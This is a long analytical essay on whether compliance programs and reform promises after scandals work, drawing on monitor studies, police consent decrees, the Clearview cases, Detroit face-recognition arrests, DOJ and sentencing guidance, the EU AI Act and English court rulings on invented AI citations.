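Suppose an industry has 100 well-run firms that each commit four violations a year and 100 badly run firms that each commit ten. Suppose also that compliance programs have no effect. If 80 of the well-run firms and only 20 of the badly run firms adopt a program, the firms with programs will average 5.2 violations a year and the firms without will average 8.8. A researcher who compared the two groups would find 41% fewer violations among firms with programs, and all of that difference would come from management quality.

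Now suppose programs do cut violations by a quarter, but regulators impose them mainly on offenders, as the Australian regulator sometimes did. This time 20 well-run firms and 80 badly run firms have a program. Firms with programs average 6.6 violations and firms without them average 5.2, so the programs appear to increase violations even though they reduce them.

Differences in detection and in the quality of programs add further distortions:

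| What may be happening | How the program looks in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Better-run firms adopt programs | Better than it is |
| Firms in trouble adopt programs, and researchers compare them with other firms | Worse than it is |
| Firms in trouble adopt programs, and researchers compare each firm before and after | Better than it is, because an unusually bad year tends to precede a more normal one |
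| The program uncovers violations that used to go unnoticed | Worse than it is |
| Regulators inspect firms with programs less often | Better than it is, if the study counts violations that inspectors find |
| Many of the programs exist only on paper | Worse than a real program would look |

These distortions don't predictably cancel out, but knowing about them helps in interpreting particular studies. Kaptein's results probably overstate how well programs work, because well-managed companies are likely to have both more program components and less misconduct. The workplace-safety study found no effect, but it could have missed a real benefit if firms with safety problems adopted ethics programs sooner.

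Toffel and Short dealt with much of this by comparing plants with the same recent history and tracking changes within each plant. Before reporting themselves, plants had also followed the same trend in accidental releases as their matches. But matching can't account for a change inside a plant that appears in no record. A new manager who takes pollution seriously might report an old violation, start regular audits and replace a leaking tank in the same month. The fall in spills would then be partly due to the manager, and ordering audits at a plant with an indifferent manager would achieve less. The 20% therefore probably overstates what a regulator could achieve by imposing a program.

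Random inspections would remove another distortion. According to *Building Better Compliance*, the EPA once checked several hundred randomly chosen facilities against three rules. Noncompliance ranged from about 35% for the hazardous waste rule to just over 60% for the water pollution rule. If inspectors also recorded which facilities had a compliance program during random inspections, researchers could compare violation rates without relying on what firms report or on inspections aimed at places where regulators expect trouble.

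Studies of whole compliance programs would need to account for the fact that firms choose their own programs. A large company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of its subsidiaries get the full program first.

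## What happens after an organization promises to reform

After a scandal, organizations promise to reform everywhere, and a regulator, prosecutor or court decides how strictly to enforce the promise. Few organizations would leave some offices unreformed for comparison, so researchers have to learn what they can from how the organizations behave afterward.

### Who checks a promise, and what a breach costs

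Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors have pasted patients' notes into a public chatbot. At a minimum, it can publicly promise new guidelines and training. Nobody has a duty to check whether it follows through, and a promise to "strengthen our culture of privacy" is so vague that the hospital could hardly break it.

The hospital could instead give its regulator a voluntary undertaking, a written promise without legal force. The regulator can ask about progress and reopen the original case if the answer is poor, but it can't punish the hospital for breaking the promise itself.

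Australian regulators often use enforceable undertakings as an alternative to prosecution or a civil case. The organization volunteers to take certain actions, and the regulator publishes the agreement and can go to court if the organization does not deliver, according to EPA Victoria's *Enforceable undertakings*, a guide from the state's environmental regulator.

A consent order settles a case on terms that both sides agree to and that bind the organization like any other order. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can seek tens of thousands of dollars for each violation of its orders. American police departments enter a similar agreement called a consent decree, usually overseen by a federal judge who appoints a monitor to report on progress. The department doesn't have to admit guilt, but federal oversight continues until it meets specific goals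 (infonews.ca, *How federal consent decrees have been used in police reform*).

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors who believe that a company has committed a crime hold back the charges for a few years while the company pays a penalty and changes its compliance program. They drop the charges if the company complies with the agreement. (A nonprosecution agreement works much the same way but does not go through a court.) According to Gallo, Lynch and Tomy's *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (2023), the company typically has to admit the facts, so a conviction is very likely if prosecutors later decide that it broke the agreement.

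These agreements can also require the organization to pay an independent monitor, a person or team that inspects its conduct and reports to the prosecutors or the judge.

| Instrument | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody, unless journalists or opponents take an interest | Embarrassment |
| Voluntary undertaking | The regulator, if it asks for a progress report | The regulator may reopen the original case |
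| Enforceable undertaking | The regulator's inspectors | Court action over the promise itself |
| Consent order | The regulator or a judge, often with an outside assessor | Fines or, for a court's order, contempt of court |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors | Prosecution for the original crime |
| Monitor added to an order or agreement | The monitor, on site | No extra penalty, but a breach is more likely to come to light |

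The last column gives the maximum penalty, and organizations often receive a lighter one. Public Citizen, an American group that campaigns against corporate power, found 38 companies or cases in which the Justice Department brought a new criminal action after a prosecution agreement. *Sweet Deals for Corporate Wrongdoers* (2019), in which Progressive Charlestown reposted the figures, reports that the department punished only seven for breaching the agreement. Three of those (UBS, Barclays and Aibel Group) faced full prosecution. For the other four, the department extended the agreement and sometimes required another payment.

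### Why repeat cases don't give a failure rate

Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) concludes from this record that the agreements "do not prevent corporate recidivism". The 38 cases prove that an agreement can fail, but they can't show how often. That would require knowing how many companies signed one, how many broke the law again without anyone noticing, and how many would have broken the law again without an agreement.

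Nobody has the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that 400 companies signed agreements to reform and 38 later faced a new case. If prosecutors caught every repeat offender, 9.5% of the companies reoffended. If they caught one in five, 47.5% did. Even 47.5% would be an improvement if 60% would have reoffended without an agreement.

A count of repeat cases also doesn't adjust for company size. Public Citizen notes that most of the companies that repeatedly avoided prosecution are large multinationals. A bank with 200,000 employees has far more opportunities to break the law than a firm with 200, so it could have a better compliance program and still appear in the records more often.

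Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, reports that prosecutors reached 212 settlements with listed American companies between 2001 and 2018, by guilty plea or prosecution agreement. Of the roughly 184 companies these figures imply, 22 (12%) settled more than once. This is a minimum for reoffending, since it leaves out undetected crime, and companies that settled in 2018 had hardly any time to reoffend.

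### Companies that avoided a conviction

Shirley mainly compared how companies behave after a prosecution agreement with how they behave after a guilty plea, which brings a criminal conviction but usually no required reforms. The study tracked each company before and after its first settlement. Companies with agreements became less likely to face another federal prosecution or action over their accounts from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Companies that pleaded guilty showed no similar improvement. But companies with agreements were more likely to break federal, state and local regulations after settling.

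The improvement on crime is the best evidence for these agreements, and the required reforms may well explain it. But Public Citizen found that prosecutors sometimes respond to a new offense by extending the old agreement. An extension would probably not appear in the data as a new prosecution, so companies with agreements could look better than they were.

The rise in regulatory violations is also uncertain, because the database gives the year when an agency closed a case, not the year of the offense. Shirley assumed a gap of two years, but in other data the gap ran from two to four years, so some violations that the study places after the settlement may have happened before it. Shirley also warns that prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one kind of settlement, so hidden differences between the two groups of companies could explain either result.

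### While the monitor is on site

Gallo and colleagues studied 193 prosecution agreements between the Justice Department and listed companies from 2001 to 2019, about a third of which required the company to accept a monitor. Companies with a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the others while the monitor was on site. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

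Prosecutors tended to impose monitors on companies with more severe offenses, which could bias a comparison with unmonitored companies. To address this, Gallo and colleagues matched companies on their characteristics and the text of their agreements, and the result held. The choice also depended partly on politics, since the Obama administration used monitors much more than the Trump administration did. The return of violations is evidence that the monitors made a difference. If the companies had merely been recovering from an unusually bad period, violations would not be expected to rise again when the monitor left.

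Regulators might have been more lenient with companies that already had a monitor, which would reduce recorded violations but not actual ones. Gallo and colleagues checked this for companies subject to EPA inspection and found no drop in inspections.

The average company in the study committed 46 violations over the whole period, and Gallo and colleagues convert their percentages into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company. They seem to have applied the percentages to all 46 violations, although the effect lasted only while the monitor was there. A monitor therefore probably prevented fewer violations at a typical company than they estimate.

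The researchers also tried to measure companies' ethical norms by using machine learning to analyze executives' unscripted answers on investor calls. The measure improved while the monitor was on site and then slipped back. This is weaker evidence than the data on violations, because executives may simply talk about ethics more when they know prosecutors are paying attention. The improvement was more lasting where monitors stayed longer or had done similar work before.

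CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026) describes a broader approach to reform at Volkswagen after the carmaker cheated on diesel emissions tests. The monitor's mandate covered technical compliance and also company culture, including how leaders answered for their conduct and how staff reported problems. One company isn't enough evidence to tell whether reforms made this way last longer.

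Gallo and colleagues estimate that monitors directly cost companies about 2% of net income. Companies with monitors also filed fewer patents, and the decline persisted. The expense may explain why managers drop the extra effort once they can. For an AI deployer, the equivalent of a monitor would be an outsider who reads a sample of chatbot logs for two years. The drop in effort suggests that someone should keep reading the logs after the two years end.

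Agreements seldom ask directors to take over from the monitor. *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2018) found only one agreement in its data that required the company to create a board compliance committee. Many companies created one anyway within two years of a prosecution. Companies that had had a committee for at least two years were less likely to face prosecution, while those that had set one up in the previous year were more likely to. The researchers think boards hurry to create a committee once they find misconduct, hoping that prosecutors will give them credit.

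### Australian safety undertakings

In New South Wales, an employer accused of a serious safety offense can offer an enforceable undertaking instead of being prosecuted. Between January 2012 and March 2020, the state's safety regulator received 101 applications and accepted 50. Four of the accepted cases followed a death and 33 followed a serious injury. Employers most often promised extra training, certification for senior managers, new guides, outside audits and updated equipment, which are much like the promises that follow an AI scandal.

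For the *SafeWork NSW Enforceable Undertakings Program Evaluation* (2020), commissioned by the regulator, Nexus Management Consulting interviewed 18 of the 29 businesses that had finished their undertaking or were well advanced in it. Seventeen said it had led to changes related to the original incident and to longer-term improvements in their safety culture. Fourteen thought undertakings were an effective alternative to prosecution, which they saw as a one-off penalty. The typical undertaking cost 337,290 Australian dollars, so these employers did more than issue a written policy.

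The businesses' interview answers are a poor measure of safety. They had escaped prosecution through the program and so had reason to praise it, and eleven that the consultants approached did not give an interview. The finding on lasting change is based on what employers and inspectors said, not on a comparison of injury rates. The consultants also infer that the businesses probably kept their promises, since the regulator had never used its sanctions for a breach. That inference depends on how well breaches are detected. The program's inspectors do verify each undertaking, and they told the consultants that employers had done what they promised, which is better evidence than the unused sanctions.

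Some of the inspectors complained instead that undertakings included things the law already required, such as safety training and risk assessments. An employer who promises these is only promising to obey the law. The same is true of a European police force that promises, after a scandal, to complete the data protection assessment it should have done before buying the software.

The regulator also rejected 34 applications, including 13 of the 23 from employers with fewer than 20 employees and 21 of the 76 from larger ones. Comparing later injury claims at the rejected employers with claims at the 50 it accepted would be more informative than the interviews, although the accepted employers were probably better run and were larger on average.

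Undertakings might also deter other firms that hear about them. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, commissioned a pilot study of this effect after the national auditor recommended that it periodically assess how well undertakings work, according to its *Research study on Enforceable Undertakings released* (2018). UNSW, which ran the study, reports that financial firms fear undertakings, despite speculation that they are ineffective. That fear is weaker evidence of deterrence than a change in conduct would be.

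### American police under consent decrees

Police departments offer a harder test because some of the harm is difficult to hide. Goh (2020) used a database of deaths built from media reports, public records and crowdsourcing, so the data don't depend on what a department chooses to report. The study followed more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had experienced some federal intervention.

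Deaths fell by 27% in police departments that the Justice Department investigated. Consent decrees without a court-appointed monitoring team made no significant difference, while decrees with one were followed by a 29% fall. Deaths rose by 85% in departments that received only a technical assistance letter, which recommends changes but does not require them.

Goh suggests that police may see the letter as a minor penalty and feel free to carry on as before. That would explain why deaths didn't fall, but not why they nearly doubled. The 85% increase is likely to be an imprecise estimate, because the 36 departments are split among several kinds of intervention and a single department may have only a few deaths a year. Investigations also tend to follow a high-profile incident, when a department may be at its worst, so some of the 27% fall might have happened anyway. The finding that monitors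 matter is more believable, because it matches what Gallo and colleagues found in companies using different data.

Other studies are mildly favorable. *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation* followed 23 jurisdictions and found that federal intervention may be associated with modest reductions in civil rights lawsuits. The Marshall Project (2025) reports an analysis by the Mapping Police Violence database, which found that nearly three-quarters of 18 departments with reform agreements reduced their use of force. That share is hard to interpret unless we know how many departments without agreements did the same. If two-thirds of them did, the agreements added little.

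Walker, reviewing research on the federal program, finds that evaluations of individual departments have been generally favorable, though some departments have backslid. Nobody had studied the program's full effect on even one department. In *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), the Peace Officers Research Association of California makes a similar complaint about missing evidence. The association represents police officers, so it has an interest in the answer.

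These decrees require far more than a typical AI promise. Seattle's covered use of force, stops, supervision and accountability, and lasted 13 years before the court recognized that the city had completed it, according to the Justice Department. Los Angeles took 12 years. When the federal government drops a case instead, the original problems can continue. The American Civil Liberties Union reviewed hundreds of use-of-force reports from four communities where federal investigators had found unconstitutional policing, and officers there were still misusing Tasers, according to ProPublica. The federal findings had not stopped the misuse, though the review can't show whether a decree would have.

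### Facebook and Rite Aid

Two American companies, including Facebook, broke privacy promises that were already binding. In 2012 the FTC settled a complaint that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a comprehensive privacy program, on which an outside assessor was to report every two years for 20 years.

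The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls and found that they worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users through a quiz app. An outside assessor can evidently miss a serious failure when it concentrates on whether a company's stated procedures exist and work as described.

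In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, about 9% of its revenue the year before. A second order addressed weaknesses in the first. It created an independent privacy committee on the board and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally, with possible civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The company had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product and report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. The assessor could no longer rely mainly on what managers said.

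In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, now part of Meta, had not fully complied with the second order either. Meta disputed this. The agency based part of its case on gaps the new assessor had found in the privacy program. These gaps might mean the program was no better than before, but the stricter checks would also have made the same gaps easier to find.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a closer comparison for organizations that use AI. In 2010 it settled FTC charges that it had thrown pill bottles and job applications containing personal information into open dumpsters. It agreed to run an information security program, with outside audits for 20 years. From 2012 to 2020, it used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers.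 The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, had not trained staff adequately and had violated the 2010 order by failing to oversee its suppliers.

The audits under the first order concerned data security, so an auditor could do them competently without checking whether face recognition matches were correct. The 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images and the algorithms built from them. Before using any similar system, the company would have to test it for harm to customers, and it would have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last stores in 2025, so nobody will find out whether that requirement would have worked.

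### Police forces that had used Clearview

The Australian Federal Police (AFP) is the best-documented case of what follows a promise about AI. Between November 2019 and January 2020, members of an AFP-led child-protection center used a free trial of Clearview AI's face search. *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021) reproduces much of the privacy regulator's decision. The AFP already had written policies that required a privacy impact assessment for high-risk projects and listed whom staff could ask for help. Ten people registered for the trial, and none did an assessment. At least three had received no privacy training in the previous year. The AFP kept no log of the searches, and its spokesperson told the press that it did not use the tool.

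During the investigation, the AFP said it had appointed someone at the center to evaluate software, was reviewing its rules on free trials and its training module, and had commissioned a review of its privacy governance. Angelene Falk, the information commissioner, called these steps constructive but could not "be satisfied" that they would prevent another breach. The AFP had not explained how its approval process had changed since January 2020, and it gave no update on its training, which her preliminary findings had criticized.

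Falk therefore ordered the AFP to do what it had promised. OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021) explains that the AFP had to hire an independent assessor to report to the regulator on remaining weaknesses, make the changes the assessor recommended, and ensure relevant staff completed updated training. The AFP also said it had tightened control of free online trials, according to iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI*.

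Two similar cases came to light in 2023. The first involved Auror, a platform shops use to share security footage and reports of theft. More than 100 AFP staff were using it without a privacy or cybersecurity review, and the AFP suspended its use after Crikey, a news site, reported this. A senior officer had told a parliamentary hearing that Auror did not need a privacy assessment (Panichi, 2023, *Auror crime-reporting software didn't need privacy assessment, Australian police chief says*). The AFP may have started using Auror before the 2021 order, but the independent review and the new training evidently had not led it to assess the platform by 2023.

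The second case was closer to the original breach. Between January and August 2023, AFP computers connected 742 times to PimEyes and 35 times to FaceCheck.ID, two public face-search websites that the AFP had not approved. It identified about 41 users, most of whom said they were only browsing or learning about the tools. Three may have used them in investigations, on about ten occasions, according to iTnews' *Australian Federal Police officers using more online face search tools*. The AFP discovered this only because a journalist filed a freedom-of-information request. Its chief operating officer said the force had been "surprised", and promised a stocktake of all its technology and a new unit to oversee AI.

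Three possible users in a large force may be fewer than there would have been without the order. But while the AFP's improved procedures covered tools that somebody submitted for approval, officers could still open an unapproved website without anyone noticing. The force could have prevented this by blocking the two sites, or detected it by reading the connection logs it evidently had.

The documented record of the Australian Federal Police (AFP) has improved since then. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Register* lists an assessment of Auror in December 2023, months after the controversy, and one of a face-recognition system called NeoFace Reveal in September 2024. The AFP now has a committee to oversee AI and says it does privacy assessments for AI projects, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026), which follows agencies' public statements. But the register can't include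 tools that staff use without the AFP's knowledge.

The regulator did follow up on Auror. It began investigating the company in February 2024 because of the AFP's use of it, Biometric Update reported. Following up can also clear an organization. In 2024 the regulator found that a company called Property Lovers was scraping personal information. It later checked whether the company was still complying and concluded that its newer product used no personal information (OAIC report).

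Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in February 2021 after officers used Clearview without authorization. It also ordered the police to train staff further, tell the people affected where confidentiality allowed, and try to get the uploaded data erased. The police can document training and erasure, but the order did not require anyone to check a sample of officers' later searches. A lack of further reports about Clearview would therefore prove little about whether unauthorized use had stopped.

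In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner found in June 2021 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had broken the law by collecting information from Clearview, and that it couldn't account for most of its searches. The RCMP disputed the legal finding but agreed to improve its training and set up a program to vet new technology. In February 2024 the commissioner reported that the RCMP had not done enough to check whether Babel X, a commercial service that gathers online information, obtained its data lawfully. As with Clearview, the RCMP had relied on a supplier without establishing how it got its data.

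Toronto's police had also used Clearview. They told a parliamentary committee that they had lacked a proper process for assessing new technology and were drafting one, according to the House of Commons of Canada transcript. This was among the weakest kinds of commitment because it was a statement of intent with no deadline or penalty.

### Detroit after three promises

Detroit's police made increasingly binding promises about facial recognition. In September 2019 the city's civilian police board approved a policy that treated a facial recognition match as only an investigative lead. In January 2020 officers arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after a false match that predated the policy and a photo lineup that included his picture. In February 2023, when the policy had been in force for more than three years, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant,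 for a carjacking. A false match had again put an innocent person's photo in a lineup, and the victim picked it.

The rule against relying on a match alone did not prevent this, because the lineup looked like independent evidence but wasn't. Software that searches millions of faces for a resemblance will tend to find an innocent person who looks like the culprit, and a witness can then mistake that person for the culprit too. In August 2023 the police chief blamed poor investigative work and promised to restrict the use of face matches in lineups.

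The third promise came in a June 2024 legal settlement that a federal court could enforce for four years. The city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a lineup that directly followed one. It also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of color, and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used a face match to get an arrest warrant.

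It is hard to establish whether violations have recurred. Detroit police arrested a woman in January 2024, after the chief's promise but before the settlement. She later sued, alleging that face recognition had misidentified her, and the police denied having used it in her case. Such disputes are difficult for outsiders to resolve, because people who are arrested often have no way of knowing how detectives identified them. The settlement's audit covers old warrants. A yearly audit of new ones, by someone outside the department with access to its search logs, would show whether officers are following the rule in time for the court to enforce it.

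## How regulators should weigh a promise of guidelines, assessments and training

Robert Williams had to sue Detroit before its police made a promise that a court could enforce. Most regulators have to weigh promises earlier, when an organization under investigation offers guidelines, an impact assessment and a training course in the hope of a lighter penalty. American judges and prosecutors have detailed rules for weighing such measures, and those rules treat a program that existed before the misconduct very differently from one that a company promises afterwards.

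### What American judges credit

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets out how federal judges calculate an organization's fine. They start with a base fine, normally the largest of the organization's gain, the loss it caused and an amount from a table, then calculate a culpability score. Every organization starts with five points. It loses three if it had an effective compliance program when the offense occurred. It loses five if it promptly reported the offense before an investigation was imminent, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. The score determines the two multipliers that set the bottom and top of the fine range.

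The table applies these rules to a company with a base fine of $1 million, assuming that no manager took part in the offense or tolerated it.

| The company's position | Score | Range for the fine |
|---|---|---|
| No program and no report | 5 | $1 million to $2 million |
| Promised a program after the offense | 5 | $1 million to $2 million |
| Already had an effective program | 2 | $400,000 to $800,000 |
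| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Broke a court order, within five years of a conviction for similar misconduct | 9 | $1.8 million to $3.6 million |

A promised program doesn't change the score, because the program must have been in place at the time of the offense. The company also loses the reduction for a program if it unreasonably delays reporting the offense or, with some exceptions, if senior managers took part in the offense, condoned it or willfully ignored it. The company could therefore lose the reduction if an executive knows that staff are breaking the law with a chatbot and says nothing.

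The manual's definition of an effective program includes written standards, training and periodic risk assessment, which are roughly what organizations promise after an AI scandal. It also includes board oversight, monitoring and auditing, a confidential reporting line, and discipline. A program can qualify even if it failed to prevent the offense, but a repeat of similar misconduct counts against it.

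Judges have rarely granted the reduction for an effective compliance program. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, counted 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced over 30 years, of which only 11 received it. Nearly nine in ten of the organizations had no compliance program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows that in fiscal year 2025, one of the 36 organizations whose fines judges calculated using culpability scores had an effective program. None of the 36 received the five-point reduction for reporting its own offense.

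These figures would look much the same even if lacking a program did not contribute to prosecution. Grilli and colleagues, who work for the Commission, think the figures suggest it may, but about 70% of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and firms that small seldom have a formal program, whether or not they break the law. Companies with good programs may also avoid conviction, because prosecutors take the program into account before a case reaches a judge.

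### What prosecutors ask

The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions that its criminal prosecutors may ask a company. The three fundamental ones are whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in earnest and with enough resources, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors consider the program as it stood at the time of the offense and as it stands when they decide on charges, so improvements made after exposure can help the company with prosecutors, although they would not change its score in court.

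The Justice Department added questions on AI in September 2024. A senior official gave the example of AI-generated false approvals and documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. Prosecutors may ask how a company limits deliberate or reckless misuse by insiders, whether its controls keep a tool to its intended purposes, and how it trains employees to use AI. Separate questions cover whether staff follow the company's rules on private phones and messaging apps in practice, and what happens to those who don't.

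Prosecutors may examine training more closely than most employers do. They may ask whether employees learned the material and whether the company has evaluated the training's effect on their behavior, the third of Kirkpatrick's four levels. When prosecutors decide whether a company needs a monitor, they consider whether it has tested its improvements to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct, which a hospital that had only bought a course could not have done.

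These are good questions, but the department doesn't weight them or set pass marks, and it describes them as neither a checklist nor a formula. This lets prosecutors treat a bank and a small builder differently, but it also means outsiders can't tell how good an answer has to be. A company can say it evaluates its training when it only runs a satisfaction survey, and the public will rarely find out whether the prosecutor accepted that answer.

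In March 2026 the law firm Haynes Boone was still advising clients on the 2024 questions (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, *AI and Corporate Compliance*, 2026). On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance*, 2026).

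*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the main points of the new nine-page memo. Under the memo, companies should be ready to explain which tools they use to track risks, what they authorize their AI to do, and how managers learn of incidents and respond. Prosecutors may credit a program even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and early detection that leads to a fix and a report counts strongly in the program's favor. "Technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law'" do not prove by themselves that a program is effective. This point may be mainly about instructions to AI agents, but it makes as much sense for instructions to employees. It is also a reason not to rely on a technical control alone, since someone has to find out whether the control works.

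The memo creates no new legal duties and doesn't require any particular testing or record keeping. A company can therefore keep no logs of how its staff use AI, though prosecutors may hold that against it.

The biggest rewards come from a separate policy of March 2026, which the Department of Justice calls its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases. A company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly avoids prosecution, penalties and a monitor, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as pervasive misconduct, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* (2026). Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes a second tier of companies, which get no monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the guideline range.

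Under both tiers, the department gives up the monitor in exchange for information, even though monitors seem to reduce violations while they are on site. The exchange is reasonable if it brings in cases that nobody would otherwise have discovered, but bad if the company expected exposure anyway.

### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act deals mostly with duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 4, which covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

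The final version, in force since July 27, 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), falls between the two. Deployers must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

The change makes the duty depend more on what an employer does than on what its staff learn, which is understandable, since no employer can guarantee what each employee knows. But an employer can now show that it took measures by producing an invoice for a course, while a regulator would have to argue that the course did not support literacy at all to prove a breach. A deployer in the EU that responds to a scandal by promising AI training for its staff is promising largely what Article 4 already requires, which is a reason to give the promise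 little weight.

Article 26 is more demanding but covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs show who used the system and when, so a regulator can check a random sample of them instead of relying only on documents.

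Deployers don't yet have to do any of this, because the July amendment that postponed Article 27 also delayed other duties for high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 26 has the same gap for general-purpose chatbots as Article 27, so the misuse employers meet most often will fall under Article 4 and data protection law.

### The High Court on guidance alone

English judges have already ruled on a lawyer's offer of review and training. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) covers two cases in which lawyers cited nonexistent cases in court. In the first, a junior barrister acting for a homeless man denied using AI but could not coherently explain the false citations. In the second, a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor relied on the client's legal research, done partly with public AI tools. Of the 45 citations,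 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

The solicitor apologized, stopped doing litigation and reported the matter to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The solicitor promised to review best practice, take further training and never let it happen again. Counsel argued that no further action was necessary. The judges accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, but still referred the case to the SRA. They wrote that a public reprimand alone would probably not be enough, except in unusual circumstances.

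The court did not need to ask whether more training would work, because the solicitor had broken the basic duty, which every lawyer already knows, to check a source before relying on it. The judges' list of factors for deciding on a sanction includes whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation and what the lawyer did to limit the damage, but not a promise of training.

By January 2024 the Solicitors Regulation Authority and two bodies for barristers had published warnings about material invented by AI. The judges concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient to address the misuse of artificial intelligence". A few clear failures are adequate evidence for that conclusion, though two cases can't show how often guidance works.

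The judges called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers. In future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders have met their responsibilities. This gives a managing partner a personal reason to care whether the firm's rule works. The judges did not specify the measures, but they called checking an AI tool's output against an authoritative source the critical safeguard.

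The SRA has also gone beyond warnings. In May 2025 it authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help clients recover small debts. It noted that the firm's system would not propose case law, because of the risk of invented cases. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, which already make named senior managers answerable for their part of the business. That is close to what the High Court wants from the legal profession.

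### Credit, no credit, or credit for results

Regulators could give an organization credit for promising guidelines, assessments and training, give it no credit, or give credit only for measured results. Each choice depends on an assumption about who detects misuse.

Credit in the form of a lighter penalty gives a company a reason to pay for audits and controls before any violation, when it doesn't know whether it will ever need them. According to Grilli and colleagues, the Sentencing Commission hoped its rules would have this effect and would also lead companies to disclose offenses quickly. Credit also removes a reason to avoid looking for violations. In the EU and the UK, the duty to report a personal data breach begins when an organization becomes aware of it, so one that never checks its logs will seldom have anything to report.

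The size of the discount matters more than it may seem. Suppose that a company has found misuse, and that outsiders would discover it with probability p. If the company stays silent, its expected penalty is p times the full amount. If it reports, it pays the full amount less the discount. On penalties alone, reporting is cheaper only when

discount > 1 − p

A 75% discount therefore makes reporting worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 25%, and a 50% discount only if it is above 50%. Outsiders are rarely that likely to discover careless AI misuse. A complete waiver makes reporting better than silence whatever the chance of discovery, which is an argument for the top tier of the Justice Department's policy. Regulators can also raise the chance of discovery. The department's fraud division plans a program to encourage tips from whistleblowers, as Appel (2026) reports in *Whistleblower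 program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*. The formula leaves out bad publicity, which discourages reporting, and any extra penalty for concealment, which encourages it.

This reasoning supports giving companies credit for looking for misuse, reporting it and already running a program to prevent it, but not for promises. A company that offers a course after a journalist has exposed it has neither prevented nor disclosed the misuse. Credit for existing programs also assumes that regulators can tell a working program from a cosmetic one. Edelman's research on judges who deferred to employers' written policies is a reason to doubt that.

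Refusing all credit would spare regulators that judgment. An organization that has just been caught has every reason to promise reform, the promise costs it little, and the regulator may never check. In the repeat cases that Public Citizen collected, even prosecutors seldom punished the breach of an agreement. If the penalty reflects the harm, the organization has an incentive to choose whatever prevents misuse most cheaply, and the regulator doesn't need an opinion on courses or assessments. The penalty must also make up for all the violations that nobody detects:

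penalty per detected violation = harm ÷ detection rate

Suppose pasting a resident's file into a public chatbot does €500 of harm on average, and outsiders detect one case in 50. The right penalty is then €25,000 for each file they detect. But at that rate, a council that checked its own logs and reported 600 files would owe €15 million for €300,000 of harm, and other councils would avoid checking theirs.

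Giving no credit for promises therefore suits misuse that outsiders can find without help, such as invented citations. The High Court could give the solicitor's promises no weight because it didn't need the solicitor's help to discover the fake cases. But a data protection authority usually needs the deployer's help, because most of the evidence is in the deployer's own logs.

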